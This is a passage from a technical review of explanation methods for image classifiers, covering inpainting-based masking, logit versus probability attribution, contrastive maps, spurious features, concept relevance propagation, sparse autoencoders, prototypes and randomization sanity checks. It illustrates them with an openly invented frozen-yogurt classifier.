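Agarwal and Nguyen tried to make the altered pictures look normal by adding DeepFill, a model that fills holes in photographs, to three attribution methods. With LIME's usual grey fill, the classifier labelled about a fifth of the altered pictures as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom. With DeepFill, the labels were spread almost evenly. The attribution maps improved less. The error in locating the object fell from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME, and from 24.4% to 24.0% for a simplified mask search.

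DeepFill could replace a bird with background, but when filling in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. It was therefore suitable for deletion searches but not preservation searches.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) repeated the LIME experiment with LaMa, a newer infill model. The distance between the altered pictures and real ones, based on a classifier's internal features, was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for LIME's usual local mean and 56.5 for DeepFill, the older infill model. By this measure, DeepFill's infill was less natural than the local mean's flat patches.

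LaMa caused the opposite problem by filling the hidden area too well. In a photograph of rose hips, the mask left slivers of fruit along its edge, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from them. Kolek and colleagues had avoided infill because of this risk. When Lindl and colleagues widened the mask by a few pixels, LaMa painted background instead, and the class probability fell sharply.

In another picture, eight rules for choosing a flat colour all failed to rank a band-aid as the most important region for the class "band-aid", while LaMa with a widened mask succeeded. Agreement among maps made with different flat colours is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The new method takes about 12 seconds per map, compared with 4 for ordinary LIME, and its rankings vary slightly more between runs.

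Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, produce even better infill, but Lindl and colleagues considered them too slow for the thousand or so altered pictures that LIME needs. They are more practical when there are few regions to test. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) uses one to study which regions of a picture matter for answering a question about it, with about seven candidate objects per picture. Before the diffusion model fills a gap, another model lists what should and should not appear there to make the original answer false.

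Choosing the replacement this way makes the question more specific. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test that fills the highest-ranked patches with content from the classifier's second-ranked class. If that class were ice cream for the yogurt picture, the test would show which parts distinguish frozen yogurt from ice cream, and a white swirl common to both might count for little. The test never fills more than half the picture, because beyond that the diffusion model often just adds another object. Preservation searches usually hide much more than half, so better infill has not solved their problem.

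In medicine, the right replacement is often clearer. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) mentions studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue.

### Correcting the scores

Sridhar and colleagues keep the crude fill and correct the classifier's output. In their example, a transformer recognised a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. A transformer that receives black patches can therefore still suffer from missingness bias. Their correction, MCal, is a linear formula applied to the logits z:

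R(z) = Wz + b

They fit W and b on pairs of intact and masked pictures, so that the corrected prediction for the masked picture matches the original prediction for the intact one as often as possible. The classifier's weights stay the same. The correction works best with a separate W and b for each fraction of patches hidden.

Across medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining did better on the brain scans. The bias measure only compares how often each class is predicted with and without masking, so a correction could restore the right number of tumour predictions but assign them to the wrong scans. Sridhar and colleagues also found that accuracy on masked inputs improved, which makes this less likely. But MCal needs many examples when there are many classes. For the 101 classes in Food-101, W and b would contain 10,302 numbers,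 and for ImageNet about a million.

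## Why does one picture also give maps for ice cream and waffles?

The mask search uses the logit of one chosen class, so it can make a map for any class, however improbable. Food-101 has 101 classes, so the yogurt picture would have 101 possible isolation maps, including one for hamburgers.

In *ML Interpretability*, Jamil remarks that the model "may also classify it as a waffle" with very low probability. The low probability means only that the waffle logit is far below the winning one. An ordinary classifier gives the same picture the same scores every time, so rerunning it will never change this picture's label to "waffles".

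The brightness of a map doesn't show how probable the class is either. For the invented yogurt classifier with a size penalty of λ = 2, the preservation search leaves the swirl fully visible for frozen yogurt and ice cream, and the berries fully visible for waffles. The marked region has a mask value of 1 on all three maps, although the probability is 98.2% for frozen yogurt, 1.8% for ice cream and 0.03% for waffles.

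### Entanglement

As Leap Labs' engine generates a prototype for a class, it checks for entanglement by recording which other classes share features with that prototype. The company treats unexpected entanglement as a sign that the model is likely to make mistakes in use. Jamil gives cheesecake and dog as an example of two classes that should share no features.

Frozen yogurt and ice cream are entangled in the invented classifier because the swirl raises both logits. The classifier also confuses them, because the swirl always adds more to the frozen yogurt logit. It would predict frozen yogurt for a photograph of ice cream with the same swirl.

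Classes can share features because they look alike or because they appear together. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds among ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 network often ranked near the top for the same picture. Hare and wood rabbit formed a group because they look alike, and mouse and computer keyboard because they are often in the same photograph. If Jamil is right, the ice cream map comes from classes looking alike and the waffle map from classes appearing together.

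Jamil does not measure entanglement in the food classifier, so the only sign of it in the demonstration is that the two maps look alike.

### A logit, a probability and a contrast

Hiding the swirl can make ice cream more probable, even though the ice cream map marks the swirl. In the invented classifier, hiding it raises the probability of ice cream from 1.8% to 11.4%, because frozen yogurt loses more points than ice cream does.

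The waffle map can also mislead because, from the berries alone, the classifier gives waffles a probability of only 9.0%, behind frozen yogurt at 66.5% and ice cream at 24.5%. The berries raise the waffle logit by 3, but it starts 4 below the other two, and the berries also raise the frozen yogurt logit by 1.

The table distinguishes three quantities that a map could explain: a class's logit, its probability, and its lead over one other class. The table in the background of the picture affects none of them.

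| Quantity | Swirl | Berries | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added to the ice cream logit | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ice cream probability with the region hidden (1.8% before) | 11.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Points added to ice cream's lead over frozen yogurt | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Points added to the waffle logit | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Waffle probability with the region hidden (0.03% before) | 4.2% | 0.004% | 0.09% |
| Points added to waffles' lead over frozen yogurt | −5 | +2 | −1 |

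The berries support waffles by all three measures, but the swirl supports ice cream only by the logit. Nothing in the picture favours ice cream over frozen yogurt. The ice cream map looks more natural than the waffle map, but what it shows depends more on which score the software explains.

The effect is unusually strong here because the classifier has only three classes. If it had 98 more, each with a logit fixed at 1, hiding the swirl would lower the probability of ice cream from 1.7% to 0.9%, because that probability would also depend on 98 classes whose logits the swirl does not raise. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) likewise reports that the difference between explaining logits and explaining probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows.

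Explaining logits has a more basic flaw, which *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) demonstrates for linear models. Suppose we add 4 points to all three logits of the invented classifier whenever the table is visible. The probabilities stay the same for every picture, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But at λ = 2 the search now marks the table on all three maps. A region that appears on several maps may therefore have no influence on any prediction. *How to Probe* (2025) makes the same point with two equivalent final layers that produce visibly different explanations.

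Explaining the probability avoids this flaw but introduces another. The gradient of a probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows a picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, where the logit map highlights the animal but the probability map does not. To fix this, it explains the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability.

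### Methods that compare classes

Contrastive attribution methods ask why the classifier prefers one class to another. The simplest approach is to subtract one class's map from the other's. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, start from a type of map, HiResCAM, whose cells add up exactly to the logit. If A_k is the map for class k, the contrast with class j is

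C_kj = A_k − A_j

Anything added equally to all the maps cancels out. The differences also determine the probability exactly:

p_k = 1 / [sum over all classes j of exp(−total of C_kj)]

In the invented classifier, frozen yogurt leads ice cream by 4 and waffles by 8, so its probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸), or 98.2%, where the 1 is frozen yogurt's own term, e⁰. Half of the lead over waffles comes from the starting values, which don't belong to any region. Setpal and Liu avoid this complication by assuming that the last layer has no starting values.

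With more than two classes, a method must decide how much each rival counts. Gu, Yang and Tresp gave all rivals equal weight in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). Wang and Wang found that equal weights hardly changed the Grad-CAM maps of a classifier with 200 bird classes, because each rival counted for so little. Subtracting only the strongest rival makes the maps for the top two classes exact opposites and ignores the third. They therefore weight each rival by its share of the probability that remains after removing the target class t:

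φ_t − sum over s ≠ t of α_s φ_s, where α_s = exp(y_s) / [sum over k ≠ t of exp(y_k)]

Here φ_s is the map for class s, and y_s is that class's logit. For many gradient methods, this provably gives the same map as explaining the probability, apart from its scale. In the invented classifier, frozen yogurt is the only close alternative to ice cream and receives 99.97% of the weight, so the swirl gets about 3 − 5 = −2.

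Their main example is a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The classifier gave it a 22% probability of being an albatross and 73% of being a northern fulmar. They blurred the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against "albatross", which should have raised the albatross probability but lowered it below 5%. When they chose the pixels with the weighted version, the albatross probability rose to 84%.

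Wang and Wang ran a larger test on five collections, including Food-101. They used pictures whose second-ranked class had a probability above 10%, and compared only the top two classes. On Food-101, the second class started with an average share of 29%. Blurring everything except the pixels that favoured it raised its share to 67% with plain Grad-CAM and 89% with the weighted version. The plain maps therefore contained some information about the class, but the contrast added much more. The yogurt picture would not have qualified, because all the classes below the top one had a combined probability of only 2%.

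Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test on bird photographs and obtained very similar numbers, but their heat maps showed much larger areas of negative evidence. They suspect that the two groups drew the maps differently. Wang and Wang had not described in detail how they drew theirs.

In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) let the user set the strength of the comparison. They explain y_c − γ·y_d, where d is a similar class and γ is 0.6 by default, and average the result over three similar classes. With ice cream as the only comparison, the swirl's value for frozen yogurt would be 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 3.2. To test the method, they hid the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the target class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this difference was 0.192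 for Finer-CAM and 0.174 for plain Grad-CAM. The gain is modest, and the test favors Finer-CAM because the method is designed to find pixels that matter more to the target class than to similar ones.

### When similar maps are correct

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) treat similar maps for different classes as a fault. They made maps for the two most probable classes of each picture and compared the top 5% of pixels. A method passed if the typical overlap was significantly below half. Of five established methods related to Grad-CAM, only one passed on a ResNet and only one on a VGG network. All five passed on DenseNet, but four failed when the maps came from a different layer.

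Two matching maps can be correct, though these failures are a good reason to be suspicious of them. In the invented classifier, frozen yogurt and ice cream both depend mainly on the swirl, so a correct method for explaining logits should give them the same map. A method that always produced different maps would pass the overlap test but be wrong about this classifier.

The method that Williamson and colleagues propose, also called CASE, can go wrong in this way. It removes from the target class's gradient g everything that points in the same direction as the average gradient h of the classes most often confused with it:

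g − [(g · h) / ‖h‖²] h

For the four regions of the yogurt picture, with ice cream as the only confused class, g is (5, 1, 1, 0) and h is (3, 0, 0, 0), so the result is (0, 1, 1, 0). The swirl's value becomes 0, even though the swirl adds 2 points to frozen yogurt's lead over ice cream. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. On VGG, though, hiding the pixels it ranked highest lowered the class probability by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.15 for two of the older methods.

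Contrastive maps are easier for people to tell apart. Xie and colleagues asked machine-learning students to match two maps to two class names. The students were right 45% of the time with a separate map for each class, which is no better than guessing, and 83% of the time with maps that contrasted the classes. First-year students without machine-learning training scored 40% and 75%. The test measures whether the maps fit people's ideas of the two classes, which a map could do without accurately reflecting the model.

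### Do waffles come with berries?

Jamil guesses that berries raise the classifier's waffle score because the waffles in its training images had berries on them. The map is some evidence that berries raise the score, but Jamil shows no evidence that the classifier learned this from the training waffles.

A first step would be to count the training pictures that contain berries. If the classifier learned from Food-101, there are 750 training pictures of waffles, which one person could check in a day. The count must also cover other classes. Suppose berries appeared in 300 of the 750 waffle pictures, 300 of the 750 frozen yogurt pictures and hardly any hamburger pictures. Berries would then help to rule out hamburgers but not to choose between waffles and frozen yogurt. A logit map for waffles might still mark the berries, but a map contrasting waffles with frozen yogurt should not.

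Someone could test the classifier directly by painting the berries out of some pictures and pasting them into others, then recording the waffle logit and its difference from the frozen yogurt logit. If the first claim is right, the waffle logit should fall without berries and rise with them. Pasting in plain shapes of the same size, as Siłkowski did with plates, would be a control. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) averages such comparisons between two classes over many pictures, but it uses concepts extracted from the network instead of edited pictures.

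Even if both tests came out as Jamil expects, the link might come from something else, such as an earlier round of training on other pictures. A stricter test would be to train a second classifier on waffle pictures without berries and repeat the edits.

The kind of data this needs already exists. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues had workers mark and outline 18 attributes, such as wheels, wings and floppy ears, in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures, then counted how often each attribute occurred in each class. A linear classifier given only a picture's list of attributes chose the correct class out of ten 93.3% of the time. The outlines also let researchers disturb or swap a single attribute.

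In the Waterbirds collection, the training pictures show waterbirds by the water and landbirds on land, so the link between object and surroundings is known in advance. Setpal and Liu report that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 98% on ordinary pictures to 41% on pictures with the surroundings swapped, below the 50% expected from guessing. Something that merely appears alongside an object can therefore decide a prediction, at least when the two appear together as consistently as in Waterbirds. Berries and waffles probably appear together much less consistently.

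### The spoon and the chocolate sauce

Fong and Vedaldi had a similar surprise in 2017, when their deletion mask for "chocolate sauce" marked a spoon. They had expected the jar of sauce to matter more. When they altered a box around each object in turn, altering the spoon lowered the score more than altering the jar. They then looked at some of the ImageNet pictures of chocolate sauce. Spoons seemed more common than jars, which they offered as one possible explanation.

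The edit is good evidence that the spoon mattered in this picture, but the explanation is less secure. Fong and Vedaldi give no count, and they compare spoons with jars within one class. A spoon is a useful clue only if it is more common with chocolate sauce than with other classes, such as soup.

### Sorting a class's features

A more systematic way to find such links is to start from the network's internal features instead of from a single surprising map. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it. For example, fingers are a spurious feature of "band aid".

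Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because people can more easily recognise what the features of such networks respond to. Its last layer before the logits has 2,048 features, each a single number. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average value by its weight in the class's logit and kept the five features with the highest products. Five crowdworkers then looked at the five pictures that activated each feature most, along with heat maps and versions altered to strengthen the feature. They voted on whether each feature's focus was the main object, a separate object or the background.

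The workers judged 160 of 1,160 features spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features among 5,000, in 357 classes. In a second check, workers confirmed that the heat maps highlighted the same visual attribute in additional pictures for 96% of the core features and 87% of the spurious ones.

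Singla and Feizi also added noise to these regions to test whether ordinary networks depend on them. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%. But across four standard networks, they found no significant difference overall between the effects of noise on spurious and core regions.

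The Salient ImageNet website lists four core features and one spurious feature for ice cream. Four of the five workers said the second most important feature was part of the main object, and one wrote that the focus was "on the scoop of ice cream". The fifth chose "separate object" but gave "I think its correct" as the reason, so single votes are not very reliable.

Another core feature for ice cream, number 43, is also important for the class "plate", where all five workers judged it to be a separate object, the food on the plate. This is more direct evidence of entanglement than two similar maps, because the same feature inside the network raises the logits of both classes. It also shows that a feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. Berries, for example, might be core for fruit salad and spurious for waffles.

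ImageNet has no class for waffles or frozen yogurt, so the website cannot be used to answer the question about the berries. Someone with access to Jamil's classifier could apply the same procedure to its waffle class. The procedure would show berries only if they were among the five most important features, and it would not show how often they appeared in the training pictures.

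## What is it in the highlighted region that the classifier responds to?

An isolation map marks a region of the image without distinguishing between the properties found there. The frozen yogurt map in Jamil's demonstration highlights the swirl, but the classifier could be responding to its white colour, gloss, ridges or outline.

Suppose one version of the invented yogurt classifier adds the swirl's 5 points to the frozen yogurt logit because the swirl is white, and another adds them because it has ridges. Both versions produce the same logits and isolation maps for this picture, because hiding the swirl removes both the white and the ridges. They would differ on a picture of chocolate frozen yogurt with the same ridges. The version that responds to white would not add the 5 points, so its frozen yogurt logit would be 3. If the ice cream logit stayed at 4, that version would predict ice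 cream, while the other would still predict frozen yogurt.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) illustrate the same problem in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* with a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. Their map marked the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe, but did not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered. Maps for other bird species also nearly always marked the head or upper body.

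### Colour or shape?

The most direct test is to change one property and leave the rest alone. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) shifted the hues in bird photographs but kept the brightness the same. The accuracy of PIP-Net, a network that compares parts of a picture with example patches from its training images, fell from 83.9% to 53.0%. Shifting the hues would not work on the yogurt because white has no hue, so the berries would change colour but the swirl would stay white. A test of the swirl would need to tint it brown, or smooth out its ridges, and record the logit after each change.

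*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) applies this idea to whole models by suppressing shape, texture or colour and measuring the effect. The study found that convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, contrary to the common view, which Pach and colleagues start from, that neural networks favour texture and colour. The results also varied by field, and models for remote sensing depended strongly on texture. The suppression is imperfect because an image without its texture can still contain fine detail that looks like texture.

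Pach and colleagues also built a classifier, LucidPPN, that keeps colour separate from the start. One branch receives a greyscale version of the picture and scores how well each part of the object, such as a bird's head, matches a class in shape and texture. The other branch receives a small colour version and scores each pixel using only that pixel's colour. LucidPPN multiplies the two scores at each position, takes the highest product for each part, and averages these over the parts.

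A food classifier of this kind could give the swirl one score for its colour and another for everything else. It could not distinguish the ridges from the outline, because the grey branch handles texture and shape together. It would also explain only its own predictions, not those of the classifier in Jamil's video. Separating colour from the rest also reduces accuracy. LucidPPN classified 81.5% of bird pictures correctly, compared with 86.6% for a similar network with a single colour branch. On cars, the difference was only 0.3 points, and the grey branch alone did as well as both branches together, presumably because the same car model comes in many colours.

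### Exaggerating the evidence

Another approach is to alter the picture so that the class score rises, and then look at what changed. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from the original photograph x₀ and searches for an altered image x that maximises

f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

Here f is the score of a class or of a feature inside the network, τ is a random crop with added noise, and h gives the activations (the numbers the network calculates) at a chosen layer. The first term raises the score, and the second keeps the altered image's activations close to those of the original. At each step, the program averages the result over 16 random crops and adjusts the image's frequencies, which produces more natural pictures than adjusting individual pixels.

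A penalty on differences in layers near the start of the network works best, because the changes then mostly exaggerate details that were already in the image. A penalty on pixel differences leads to faint patterns all over the picture, and a penalty at a very deep layer lets invented details appear. In one example, a classifier had labelled a barber shop as a truck. Changing the image to strengthen the "truck" prediction turned the folds of a curtain into the side of a truck, which suggests that the folds had misled the classifier.

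In the yogurt picture, the method might deepen the ridges or make the swirl whiter. For waffles, it might make the berries redder but also draw a waffle grid into the swirl. *Feature Accentuation* shows this risk with a picture of an iguana that gained features of a school bus, although "school bus" was among the classes the picture suppressed most. The paper's remedy is to show changes only where an attribution map marks evidence for the class, and an isolation map could be used the same way. A lack of change is also ambiguous, because a picture that already shows the feature almost perfectly would change little.

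In one test, people chose which of two new pictures would strongly activate an internal feature. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with real pictures that activated the feature, and 58.4% with accentuated pictures. The 2.5-point advantage of accentuated pictures over real ones is smaller than the reported error of about 5 points on each figure.

### Splitting one map into several

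Concept relevance propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, keeps the picture as it is and divides the map by the network's internal features. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a class's logit and passes it back through the network layer by layer:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

R_j is the relevance of unit j, z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to unit j. Each unit therefore passes its relevance down to the units that contributed to it, in proportion to their contributions. The concept version keeps the relevance of a few chosen channels, or feature maps, and sets the rest to zero before continuing towards the pixels.

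Suppose the invented classifier has three channels between the picture and the frozen yogurt logit. Leaving aside the starting value of 1, the relevance could divide as follows:

| Channel | Swirl | Berries | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| White surface | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ridges | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Red dots | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary map (sum) | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The white-surface channel has a relevance of 4. Three quarters of its input came from the swirl, so the swirl receives 3 of that 4. The ordinary map gives the swirl 5 and the cup 1, but it doesn't show that the white-surface channel contributes to both.

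The channels in a real network aren't labelled. To find out what one represents, Achtibat and colleagues collect the pictures in which it contributed most to a prediction and crop them to the part that mattered. These may not be the pictures that activate it most. Judged by the pictures that activated them most, several channels that supported the ImageNet class "safe" seemed to respond to white strokes. The pictures in which they contributed most showed that the network used them to detect written characters, in this case a watermark. One of these channels also supported "mop", "can opener" and other classes whose pictures had similar watermarks, but for "puma" it responded to whiskers.

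The method could also clarify why the maps for frozen yogurt and ice cream look alike. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that responded to buttons and keys. For pictures of remote controls, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of the class and a channel for keyboard keys counted against it. For laptops it was nearly the reverse. A classifier can therefore use the same region for two classes for different reasons, and the split maps would show whether it does so with the swirl.

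People given these explanations were better at judging whether a planted black border had influenced a prediction than people given ordinary maps, though they found the explanations less clear. Someone still has to choose the names by deciding what a set of example pictures has in common, which is difficult if a channel responds to several unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate such mixtures. It rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many possible features, of which only a few should be active at once. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last feature layer divides each picture into 7 by 7 cells and describes each cell with 768 numbers, x. The autoencoder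 turns these into 8,192 feature values, z, and then tries to reconstruct x:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the mean squared difference between x̂ and x, plus 0.01 times the average size of the values in z. The second term pushes most feature values towards zero.

Sharma then looked at the 50 image patches that activated each feature most. One feature mainly responded to the windows of business jets and another to the windows of airliners, a distinction that a heat map over the windows could not show. Others were less consistent. One responded mostly to rear landing gear but sometimes to the area around the engines, and only on Boeing 737s.

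To test whether the classifier uses a feature, Sharma sets the feature's value to zero, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the classifier. As controls, Sharma removes a random feature or reconstructs the activations without removing any. Sharma also blurs the patch itself, which removes all the features there. Comparing the two methods is useful for the yogurt picture because zeroing a "white surface" feature would leave the ridges, while blurring the swirl would remove both. Sharma found that the evidence was often spread over several regions and features, so zeroing the "white surface" feature might have little effect even if the classifier used it.

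In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) traced features through all the layers of a vision transformer. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the main features in the early layers responded to green. Features for round shapes appeared in the seventh layer, and a few layers later one feature responded only to Granny Smiths. Someone who looked only at the last layers would find a feature for the whole fruit and learn little about colour or shape. The same could happen with frozen yogurt. The method averages each feature over the whole picture, so locating the evidence would still require an isolation map.

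For the class "freight car", Kim and colleagues found a feature that responded to graffiti. They removed one such misleading feature for each of seven classes, which made the model better at telling pictures of the class from pictures that had only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Because removing the features had the expected effect, this is stronger evidence of what the classifier responds to than a plausible name for a feature.

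### Leap Labs' prototypes

The prototypes that Leap Labs' engine generates may show which properties a model associates with a class. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, create them as follows:

1. Start with random pixels and adjust them until all classes are about equally probable.
2. Randomly resize, rotate and shift the image.
3. Change the pixels to raise the target class's logit, with a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels.
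4. Repeat the second and third steps, for 512 steps in all.

The loss combines the negative logit and the penalty. Critics had shown that images generated this way can activate a network very differently from photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow compared prototypes for 11 ImageNet classes with 100 photographs per class. At every layer, they used a rank correlation to measure how closely each image's activations matched the average for its class.

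| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Prototypes were also closer to the average than photographs were by a second measure, the total difference in activations, in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of InceptionV1. These results only partly answer the criticism, because any single photograph has its own background and lighting, so an image can be closer to the average without showing what the model relies on. Tagade and Rumbelow also chose the random distortions by trying 125 combinations and keeping the one with the best correlation, although they did this on goldfish, which were not among the 11 classes.

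The prototype for "academic gown" contained a light-skinned face. ResNet-18 then recognised the gown in 72.5% of pictures of lighter-skinned people and 60% of pictures of darker-skinned people. With about 50 pictures per group, that difference could be due to chance. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that a network can be built so that its prototypes contain nothing typical of the class, and that they cannot prove the method will always be useful.

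*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test, in which the answers were known to the organisers. They had trained a classifier to make particular mistakes, so that a spoon in the picture, for example, could make it predict "lawn mower". Entrants had to guess four secret triggers using any method. Tagade and Rumbelow correctly guessed the spoon, a carrot and a chair, but mistook a potted plant for a Christmas tree. Two of the other four entries identified all four triggers.

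Maximising a class's logit tended to bring out the strongest natural features of the class and obscure the trigger, so for the contest Tagade and Rumbelow used an objective based on cosine similarity instead and rewarded variety among the images. They reported that natural features still obscured triggers to some extent, and that this might make the method hard to use for finding triggers at scale. A prototype for "waffles" could likewise show a grid pattern and no berries, even if berries raise the waffle logit.

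### Can people recognise internal features?

All these methods end with a person looking at pictures and naming a property. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model could do this for sparse autoencoder features. The language model read captions of image patches along with a feature's activations, proposed a concept, and used it to predict the activations in other pictures. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. Yet all the autoencoders reconstructed the vision models' activations well, so good reconstruction does not mean people can understand the features.

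Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this one or with each other. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's scores for individual pictures had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' scores, but the survey covered only two features, and the confidence interval was 0.13 to 0.87. The captions also leave out visual detail, so a low score may reflect a poor caption more than a feature that is hard to interpret.

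*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 377 participants and six vision transformers. Participants saw example pictures for a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new picture or described it in words. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled pictures. They scored between 71 and 80 for four models of similar size trained on large collections without class labels. Such models are often used as a basis for other classifiers. People's descriptions of these four models' features also agreed less.

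Features confined to a small area were easier to understand. Accuracy on standard tasks did not predict the scores, though six models are too few to rule out a connection. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest click score. So someone who feels sure that a feature on the swirl means "ridges" may still be wrong, and would need to flatten the ridges or remove the feature to find out.

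## How can a map be checked against the model?

A map for an ordinary photograph can't be checked against the correct map, since nobody has one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls ground truth for real images "fundamentally ill-defined", because a network may rely on shortcuts that no person would think of.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of truth: the features that determine the label in the world, and the features that influence the model's output. A map should match the second, even when the model relies on a spurious cue.

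A map's plausible appearance is weak evidence that it reflects the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the outlines.

Deletion and insertion scores aren't conclusive either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, points out that these scores depend on the size of the hidden pieces, what fills them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

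### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues turned the comparison with the edge detector into a test. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the network's weights. They randomized the layer that produces the logits, then each layer below it in turn, until no trained weights remained. After each step, they made a new map and measured its similarity to the original.

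"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes a test that shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which had produced nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog, still produced almost the same map however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had scrambled several blocks of layers. The maps still ranked the pixels similarly if one ignored plus and minus signs, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between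 the picture and a baseline, so the picture's shapes appear in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

Suppose scrambling changes the invented yogurt classifier's frozen yogurt logit to 1 − 2s + b + 4t. With a size penalty of 2, a correct preservation search would now mark only the table. A program that ignores the classifier and outlines the main object would still mark the swirl, so it would fail the test. But a program that marks a random spot each time would probably pass, even though it also ignores the classifier.

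Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make this objection precise in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between maps, depends on how the two maps vary together. Unrelated noise doesn't vary together, so it gets close to the best possible result on the randomization test. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and the test cannot distinguish their noise from real sensitivity to the weights.

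Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should sometimes stay similar when a network's upper layers are scrambled. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, with their trained weights, and g is the scrambled upper layers. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the network respond to it, so a correct map leaves that pixel blank before and after scrambling. When they scrambled the upper layers of a VGG-16 network, maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation still marked the outline of a fish but not the surface of a lake.

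Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the thousand classes still correlated with the original ones. The scrambling had barely changed the model, so a small change in the map was consistent with its behavior.

These arguments explain why maps stay partly similar when the model is partly scrambled. They explain much less well why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled the whole model. Yet Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation predicted which regions would lower the score when blurred better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients did, the reverse of the order in the scrambling test.

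Whether a method passes the test may depend partly on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its maps marked the object each network needed and differed from those of a random network. In a photograph with one main object, a correct map and an edge detector may both mark that object, which makes it hard for the test to distinguish them.

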